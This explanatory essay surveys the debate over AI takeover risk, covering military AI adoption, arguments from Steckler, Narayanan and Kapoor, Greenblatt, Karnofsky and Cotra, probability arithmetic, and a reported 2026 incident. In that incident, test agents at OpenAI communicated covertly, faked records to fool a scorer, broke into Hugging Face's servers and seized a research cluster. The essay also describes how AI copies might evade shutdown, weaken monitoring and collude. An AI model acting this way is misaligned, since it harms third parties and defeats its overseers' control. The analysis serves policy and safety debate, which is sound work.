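False information from AI can also prompt crewed forces to act. Johnstone (2026), in *The Real Danger Of AI*, cites a CNN story from September about an AI-assisted intelligence report that wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons. US military aircraft were already in the air when people found the error. The AI's error was not deliberate, but an AI that wanted to start a war would not necessarily need to control any weapons.

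Leaders who formally control an army can't always use it, which is a problem for Steckler's third route. The Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB took part in the coup attempt of August 1991, but it collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI that had deceived or blackmailed a president would face the same difficulty. But troops would probably obey an order to stand down more readily than an order to attack their own citizens, because they would only have to do nothing.

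### How fast the US military adopts AI

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, published Steckler's report on barriers to military AI in August 2026. The report supports in detail his claim that the military changes slowly, but it isn't independent evidence, since he wrote both pieces. He describes eight barriers: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, the difficulty of fitting new systems into units, and human oversight.

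One of his main examples is Replicator, a Pentagon program that was supposed to deliver thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. By its August 2025 deadline, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most of them were a model that costs about $100,000, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Commanders can also leave a new system unused. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi militants in 2024, the captain of a US warship postponed installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

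Other analysts disagree about the overall pace. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes the Pentagon as one of many large organizations whose impressive AI pilot projects fail to spread. But according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI reached 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, more than 42% of everyone who works in defense. Those users have built 100,000 AI agents of their own. The examples from Steckler and CNAS differ enormously in speed:

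| Project | Stages compared | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **Army fitness test** | Start of development to final version | 12 years |
| **Fire Scout unmanned helicopter** | Contract to clearance for operations | 7 years |
| **LUCAS attack drone** | Contract to use in combat | Less than a year |
| **GenAI.mil** | Order to launch | 54 days |

Militaries can adopt cheap hardware much faster than expensive hardware, and software faster still. Using a chatbot to summarize documents is very different from letting it fire missiles, so the 1.7 million users don't refute Steckler. But they suggest that AI will advise and inform the military long before it operates most of the weapons. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyberoperations.

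Being offline also offers less protection if the military installs the AI itself. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, describe a plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks. A misaligned model on those networks would already be behind the barrier that keeps hackers out, though it still couldn't directly control a helicopter that isn't connected to any network.

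Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to lower most of the barriers, though some technical and industrial problems would remain. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But even while fighting for survival, it has not handed its drones over to AI. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the available autonomous systems. It might hand over control if those systems improved, since AI-assisted navigation already raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

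Poor communications also give armies a reason to use autonomous weapons. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations. Crews who can fight without a connection are hard for an AI to disable from a distance, but a drone that has lost contact with its pilot is useful only if it can make decisions itself.

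The barriers Steckler relies on are not permanent, and he wants some of them removed. He urges the Pentagon to adopt useful AI faster so that the United States doesn't fall behind, but to keep thorough testing and human authority over the use of force. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%. A doom skeptic who counts on military inertia is therefore relying on something the US government is trying to eliminate, including some of the testing Steckler wants to keep.

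### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general account of why an AI may not get to do what it is able to do. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far it can change the world around it. It attributes human power to tools, not raw intelligence, and calls "superintelligence" an incoherent idea because it conflates capability with power. A general who has just retired, for example, knows as much about war as before but can no longer order anyone to fight. An AI might likewise be able to plan a brilliant campaign but lack the money, weapons or authority to carry it out.

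If an AI's capability and its power are separate, people can limit its power without making it less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires). These methods don't depend on giving the AI the right goals, so they could still work if alignment failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain power slowly. A review in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages with an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use that tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion is slowest where errors have serious consequences, because organizations have to change how they work and need evidence that a system is reliable. Capability tests provide little of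 that evidence. In a presentation on AI and law, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Adoption so far mostly supports this. Only 19.5% of American companies used AI in May, and 36.1% of those with more than 250 employees, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune (2026). Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that Waymo spent over a decade teaching its cars to drive before it opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public. By June 2026, though, the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. People were slow to let the cars drive themselves, but did so once the cars had proved reliable. Skorburg thinks the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it protects people from a takeover for now, but that the gap won't last.

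War is an awkward case for the theory because, as Steckler points out, a country fighting for survival may find that fielding a weapon too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. An army might accept an AI system that would be too risky for any hospital if it fears a rival's AI more than its own.

Critics disagree about how much Narayanan and Kapoor's view rules out. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts their points about reliability and slow adoption but thinks they understate AI's impact. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions made by someone like Apple's Tim Cook. On that interpretation, "normal" AI would eventually make a large share of society's important decisions, but more gradually and with more supervision than in *AI 2027*.

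Kapoor has not changed his mind about the gap between tests and real work, as his reaction to METR's November update showed. He and Narayanan have announced in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their book on the framework is due in 2027.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, and risk proponents ignore it when they assume that an AI smarter than people would end up in charge. But the two are still connected, because employers give more responsibility to employees who do well and are likely to do the same with AI.

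### Why people might hand over control

In the most persuasive takeover stories, people willingly give AI power, without any initial hacking or conquest. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the most plausible story may be one he calls "humans give the AIs everything they need".

The story begins inside an AI company, where misaligned systems do most of the research. They sabotage the experiments that would expose them and otherwise behave well. They help to cure diseases and build up industry, and people conclude that alignment has succeeded. The economy and the armies come to run on AI. The systems don't need to act aggressively unless people get in their way, which may never happen. Offline tanks don't prevent the takeover in this story because their owners have replaced them by then.

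Greenblatt also describes a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army and the robots then seize power. Until the coup, each country is pleased with its progress because it fears the other's. He thinks neither story requires AI to be very superhuman.

Such an army would presumably have an off switch, but Greenblatt points out that a good one is hard to design. It has to resist tampering by a very clever AI, and its signal has to reach every robot even if the AI tries to block it. A country could keep a conventional army in reserve, but it would have to be strong enough to beat the robots, and a country that could afford both would be tempted to spend the money on the better army.

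Ajeya Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* why caution may be a disadvantage. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software companies already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Eventually, she argues, every country's military would depend wholly on AI for defense against other countries' AI-run militaries, and a government that kept people in charge of every decision would lose.

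Rival AI systems might prevent a takeover by keeping each other in check. Cotra replies that misaligned systems in the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. This is possible, but each would have to trust the other to share power afterwards, and either could betray the plot. Similar training might make them more likely to agree.

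Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, shows how automation removes the protection that defeated the Soviet plotters. Human soldiers mostly obey, but they can question or delay an order, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. As AI systems that always carry out their orders replace soldiers and then officers, fewer and fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force. In the extreme case, a single hack, coup or misaligned system at the top would be enough to take control of the whole force.

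Torges recommends copying the safeguards that nuclear powers use, such as verifying that orders are genuine, limiting how much of the force any one part can command, and requiring several people to approve its use. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control, but they tend to resist the third because it restrains them. Requiring several people's approval matters most when an AI has deceived a leader, while limiting what each system can command does more against a misaligned system lower in the chain of command.

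Greenblatt's account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 also gives a reason to doubt that reliability will be a safe test for handing over power. Companies penalize models for cheating they detect, which makes cheating rarer. But some of the training may teach models to cheat only where people won't notice. The remaining incidents would then be less frequent but more serious, and the models would look reliable enough to use almost everywhere. People inside the companies might see worrying signs and still not stop, because their competitors wouldn't.

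Greenblatt doesn't consider this inevitable. He can also imagine trustworthy early AI systems making their successors more trustworthy. He told 80,000 Hours that people disagree a great deal about how much an AI's chances of taking over would improve with extra thinking. A misaligned AI may also have to act before it is ready, because a newer model might replace it, as titotal argued, or because people might learn to detect it. Greenblatt places some of his hope in creating that situation.

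The willing handover addresses Steckler's point about crewed equipment, but not his point about time. Suppose people have an independent 10% chance each year of discovering that their AI systems are deceiving them. The deception would then have a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of lasting three years, but only a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% chance of lasting 20. A slow military therefore makes Greenblatt's story considerably less likely, provided people keep looking for deception and would act on what they found. If the systems became better at hiding it as they became more capable, the yearly chance of discovery would fall and the extra time would help much less.

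### The many-copies argument

A takeover might not need superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through numbers. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. The attackers' lack of bodies on Earth would not be enough to make anyone feel safe.

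His numbers come from an earlier report by Cotra. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level system could use the same chips to run a great many copies. As an illustration, suppose that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power for one training run could support

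10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year

Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million AI copies. That would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on fewer.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a human-level model took only 10²⁶ operations to train and needed as much computation to run as in the example, the same formula would give only about 32,000 copies. But a large company owns far more computing power than one such run requires, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Even 20 million is far more than the number of soldiers in any army, although the AIs would be doing computer work.

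Karnofsky thinks the copies would first need a safe base, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. They might recruit human allies with money, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have them rent property and computers under their own names. The copies might also fake their work records, so that a company believed its servers were making money for it. From such a base they could develop weapons or break into other people's systems. Karnofsky thinks a population that large would probably find some way, so his argument doesn't depend on any one of these plans.

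Karnofsky also answers two common objections. He argues that competition between companies won't protect people if the AI systems on all sides prefer to cooperate with each other, because the outcome depends on the total strength of AI compared with that of humans. He adds that warning signs may not help, because AI systems could turn from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together, as people can in a civil war or revolution.

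The comparison with a revolution is useful, but revolutionaries usually have bodies, weapons and sympathizers in the army. The argument also assumes that the copies coordinate. Copies of one model would share goals more closely than the members of any human movement do, unless those goals referred to each copy's own task or survival. They would also share weaknesses, so a test that exposed one copy might expose them all. According to the many-copies argument, AIs could form a large and skilled workforce without superintelligence, but they would still have to get hard power from somebody or find a way to build it.

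### Multiplying the steps

Steckler admits that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but he considers takeover improbable because it would require so many unlikely events, which he calls "compounding unlikelihood". Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, similarly objects that each new passage of that scenario describes something less likely to happen on time than the last. But a detailed story is always less likely than its outcome, because other stories can end the same way. An estimate of how likely takeover is therefore has to include the different routes to it as well as the steps in each one.

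Suppose a route has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The whole route then succeeds about 3% of the time:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

If there are three such routes, and they are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9%:

1 − (1 − 0.03)³ ≈ 0.09

This supports a doom skeptic who puts the chance of takeover well below 50%, though 9% is still worrying. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, which is doubtful because an arms race might lead governments to adopt AI quickly, skip tests, connect their weapons to it and ignore warnings, all at once.

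Suppose that such a common cause has a 40% chance of occurring and raises the chance of every step to 90%. For each step to keep its overall chance of 50%, it must succeed about 23% of the time without the common cause, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.233 ≈ 0.5. The chance that a single route succeeds is now

0.4 × 0.9⁵ + 0.6 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 0.24

or about 24%, eight times as high as before, although no single step has become more likely. Each success is evidence that the common cause is present, so it makes the next success more likely:

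| Step | Chance considered alone | Chance if all earlier steps have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 50% |
| **2** | 50% | 71% |
| **3** | 50% | 84% |
| **4** | 50% | 88% |
| **5** | 50% | 90% |

Multiplying the right-hand column gives the correct answer of 24%, while multiplying the middle column gives 3%. The gap illustrates the multiple stages fallacy, and anyone who has estimated each of Steckler's obstacles separately could make the same mistake.

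The example gives risk proponents only limited support. If the three routes share the same common cause and are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 37%. Treating them as separate 24% chances would overstate this at about 56%, because all three tend to fail together when the common cause is absent. Although links between the steps of one route make that route more likely to succeed, links between routes reduce how much each additional route adds to the overall chance. A proponent who lists many routes to takeover should therefore not combine their chances as though the routes were independent.

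Most of the 24% also comes from the assumption that the common cause is 40% likely. If it were 10% likely and everything else stayed the same, a single route would succeed about 8% of the time. Proponents need evidence for the common cause, such as signs that governments give up testing and human control when they feel threatened. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office are a little evidence of this, but Ukraine's 50,000 new pilots are evidence against it.

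A common cause can also protect people. A frightening but limited attack by an AI might lead governments to disconnect weapons, inspect data centers and keep more soldiers, which would make every step harder at once. Steckler expects the world to become more alert while the physical obstacles remain, which would have the same effect. In the example, a route succeeds less than 0.1% of the time when the common cause is absent.

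The arithmetic doesn't settle which picture is right, but it does show what each side has to assume. Steckler gives no percentage. A skeptic who says 1% must believe either that at least one step would remain very unlikely even after the others had succeeded, or that a general rush to hand over control is itself very unlikely. A summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026) puts Greenblatt's estimate of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%. Independent steps at even odds would give a number that high only if there were a great many separate routes to takeover, so anyone who holds it has to assume that the steps are individually likely or strongly linked.

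An AI would also weigh its chances of success. Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI that wants power faces a harder choice, because it could lose the gains from cooperating if its attempt failed. An AI that saw only a 9% chance of success might never try. It might also wait, and its odds would improve as people handed over more weapons, factories and offices.

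## What incidents with AI agents show, and what each side would do

An AI that expects a better chance of seizing power later has a reason to wait, unless something stronger is likely to replace it first. titotal's prediction of warning shots relies partly on that exception. Suppose several AI systems have incompatible goals, each requiring control of nearly everything. Developers keep releasing better models, so a system that waits may soon face a rival it can't beat, or its makers may rewrite its goals in an upgrade. It may therefore try to seize power now, even with a poor chance of success. A failed attempt would be a warning shot and would make success harder for every other system plotting to take over.

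### When an AI would strike too early

Take a system that cares only about gaining control. It has a 2% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance in a year, but there is a 97% chance that a newer model will replace it before then. Waiting gives it

0.03 × 0.40 = 1.2%

so it does better to act now, although it will almost certainly fail. If the chance of replacement were 90%, waiting would give it 4%, and it would stay quiet. Small changes in the assumptions therefore decide whether people get a warning.

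Critics think a capable system would often choose to wait. It might not see its successor as a rival, because later versions of a model may want similar things or because it expects to win the successor over. titotal's argument works best for fanatical maximizers, and titotal doubts that training will produce them. A system with more flexible goals would hardly mind an upgrade and would have little reason to rebel, early or late. That leaves systems that want power but don't need all of it, and they have the least reason to hurry because they could share it with a successor.

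People also have to notice a failed attempt and respond to it. If ten systems each made an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, and defenses never improved, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity.

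Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, in which they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Some agents later returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

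| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| **July 5** | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents caused, without grasping what they were doing |
| **July 8** | Agents in a new round of tests start communicating again |
| **July 11** | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| **July 13** | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
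| **July 16** | Hugging Face announces the attack, without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| **July 19** | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
| **July 21** | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

### What the agents wanted

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the agents already had a general method for producing the answers, but believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

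Impossible tasks contributed to this behavior, and agents given them rarely gave up. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

Some agents also ended their runs early, or risked failing their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their tasks and collected access and passwords that the group might find useful. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The agents gathered the means of control because these helped with a narrow goal, and they showed no sign of wanting domination for its own sake.

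Agents had faked entries in at least 7% of the records that the investigators examined. The fakes were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), who summarized the investigation, adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents that were communicating at the height of the attack joined in, often after noting that it went beyond their task.

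The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was also the model behind about 5% of the agents, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, both of which matter a great deal to the takeover debate.

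### How people found out, and what changed

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

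OpenAI did less well. It saw signs of trouble seven weeks before its security alert and has since concluded that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. The company already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Afterwards OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to stop the activity. These are OpenAI's own statements, and the outside investigators did not check whether the measures work.

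So far this fits the skeptics' prediction fairly well. Flawed systems acted rashly, people noticed, and the company strengthened its defenses at some disadvantage to itself. But OpenAI did not recognize the danger until the agents had attacked somebody else. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that the agents did so, since outsiders would otherwise know nothing about the failures inside OpenAI. A more careful group of agents might have stayed on the company's own network, where nobody had understood the warning signs.

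### A step toward takeover or a security failure

Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last clear one. Compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, it feels to her like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" in the scale of the behavior and in the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She thinks that after another jump of this size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. In August, she expected that leading models would probably be capable of this within six months.

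Takeover could follow in stages. The hidden group would weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the group controlled the development of future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems. A reader of her post objected that most ways of seizing power, such as a robot coup, would not be available within six months. Another reader replied that her six-month timeframe seems to apply only to the first stage. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* also treats the incident as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents.

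Her 50% is a judgment of distance, not a probability, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance. It mostly describes what agents are inclined to do. The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can adopt goals nobody gave them and pursue them together, which many skeptics doubted. It provides very little evidence about whether such a group could defeat an army or keep control of a country.

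In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stresses that OpenAI had switched off protections that its public products have. He takes the threat to computer security seriously but considers the result an upper bound on what might happen in ordinary use. OpenAI's later tests partly support him, since they showed that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack the systems around them more than a hundredfold.

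He is less convincing when he calls the event a training exercise, "not a real-life incident", since Hugging Face's servers were real. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for tests on this scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single one started the exchange of messages. If one agent in a hundred had tried something similar, a hundredfold reduction would still have left a few. And AI companies often have to test models without full safeguards to find out what the models can do.

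Steckler accepts that some people foresaw early incidents of this kind with surprising accuracy. He thinks the move from hacking to physical force is much harder, but that their accuracy so far makes it tempting to assume the rest of their story will come true as well. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead argues in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that AI safety needs open cooperation and "broad access to AI for every defender". Hugging Face's trouble with commercial models supports him on defense, but attackers can also use models that anyone can download.

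The investigators' timeline also makes Hugging Face's success in shutting the agents out look less impressive. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face closed its servers the next day, so the incident doesn't show how well the company would have coped if the agents had kept going.

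The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed cases similar to OpenAI's and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. These investigations could show whether the motives in one incident are likely to reappear in a more capable model, which both sides need to know.

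### Amodei's warning about swarms

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own progress. He worries that within 6–12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to grow as AI improves.

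Berkowitz (2026) reported the warning the same month in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, but gave only the earlier of the two dates. Amodei was describing what a swarm could do by some time between March and September 2027 if nobody made the agents safer. If nothing happened in 2027, that would not prove him wrong, because companies might have fixed the problem, partly in response to warnings like his. The warning is therefore hard to score as a forecast, though it is reasonable as advice.

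The assumption that misalignment will stay the same while abilities grow is disputed. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. If this works, later swarms should be less dangerous than Amodei fears, but they could be more dangerous if the training mainly teaches models to misbehave where nobody is looking. Amodei's description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" is also too strong, since some quit and others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

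Even if Amodei is right, a botnet that controls the internet is not yet a takeover, because Steckler's helicopters would still fly. Proponents think it could be the safe base that Karnofsky says AI systems would need first. Skeptics would see it as a very expensive disaster of the sort that most forecasters already expect by 2050, and they would expect governments to respond.

Franzen, who wrote his skeptical reply nine days after the warning, thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity, and that people could defend themselves with comparably powerful AI on their side. The first claim conflicts with the orthogonality thesis and with a small piece of evidence from the July agents, which recognized that the attack was wrong and mostly joined anyway. The second claim has better support, since Hugging Face defended itself with AI, using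 a model that was not the strongest available.

Some critics object to who is giving the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. His objection is a good reason to want outside rules, but it offers little evidence about what a swarm of AI agents could do.

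### Whether warnings backfire

Pinker argued in his September letter that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Steckler worries that takeover stories will lead policymakers to dismiss the dangers of military AI, which would be one way for doomerism to backfire. He would focus on those nearer risks because they are easier to explain to policymakers and because many of the remedies would also help against a takeover.

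The response to the 2026 warnings was mixed. In July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. By September, 64% of respondents in a poll that Franzen cites thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, though critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI. President Trump and the Department of War dismissed the fears, but the White House later published an accord that recommended placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The warnings evidently did not prevent action, though nobody can say whether calmer warnings would have achieved more.

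Steckler is right that the remedies overlap, though only partly. Careful testing, secure networks and human authority over weapons are useful whether an AI is malicious or just unreliable. But better control of military AI would do little to stop a hidden group of agents inside an AI company, which is where Cotra thinks a takeover would begin.

### Slowing down or stopping

MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he proposed that AI companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of development, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first of these. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak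 to reveal much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the United States to help them pace progress.

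The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doubts that an international pause could work. It argues that every country and company would have a strong incentive to cheat, none would welcome inspections, and nobody could force a large country to comply. An effective pause would also require worldwide surveillance of computing. These objections are stronger against a long global halt than against rules for a few companies in one country, though such rules would not bind foreign rivals.

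How much delay is worth depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose AI would soon prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year delay would then cost about 30 million lives. To save more lives than that on average, it would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by at least

30 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.4 percentage points

The median proponent in the 2023 debate put the risk at 20%, so removing a fortieth of it would be enough to justify a delay. The median skeptic put it at 0.12%, which is too low to justify the delay even if it removed all of the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that the benefits would arrive quickly, which many skeptics doubt.

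Williams thinks skeptics have to plan for the possibility that they are wrong. A skeptic who gives the proponents' figure of 20% a 5% chance of being right can't consistently put the risk below 1% (0.05 × 20%). Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% must give the 20% figure less than a 1% chance of being right, which is a lot of confidence for a person who, like Williams, knows of no conclusive argument against the other side. At a risk of 1%, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it removed about two-fifths of that risk, but cheaper measures such as audits and monitoring would be easy to justify.

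### What the two camps agree on

People can therefore support many of the same policies without agreeing on the risk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought together the two people who wrote the skeptical framework and three who wrote the takeover scenario, but they still expected very different speeds of change.

Kapoor, Narayanan and the three forecasters nonetheless agree that alignment is unsolved, so safety can't depend on training alone. They want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and they support transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can track what AI companies are doing. They also agree that AI's spread through the economy can do a lot of good, and that AI's overall impact could match the internet's.

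The Hugging Face incident, which happened eight months after they published this, supports much of their list. OpenAI's training had not made its models safe, the company had left its monitors off, and outsiders learned of the problem only because another company was attacked. Both camps have reasons to keep AI away from critical systems, but skeptics mainly expect it to make mistakes there, while risk proponents fear it might use those systems to seize power.

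The agreement is narrow. It opposes only unmonitored recursive self-improvement, so a company could comply by letting AI improve itself while auditors watched. Even then, Amodei would limit the speed of improvement, and MIRI would not allow AI to improve itself at all.
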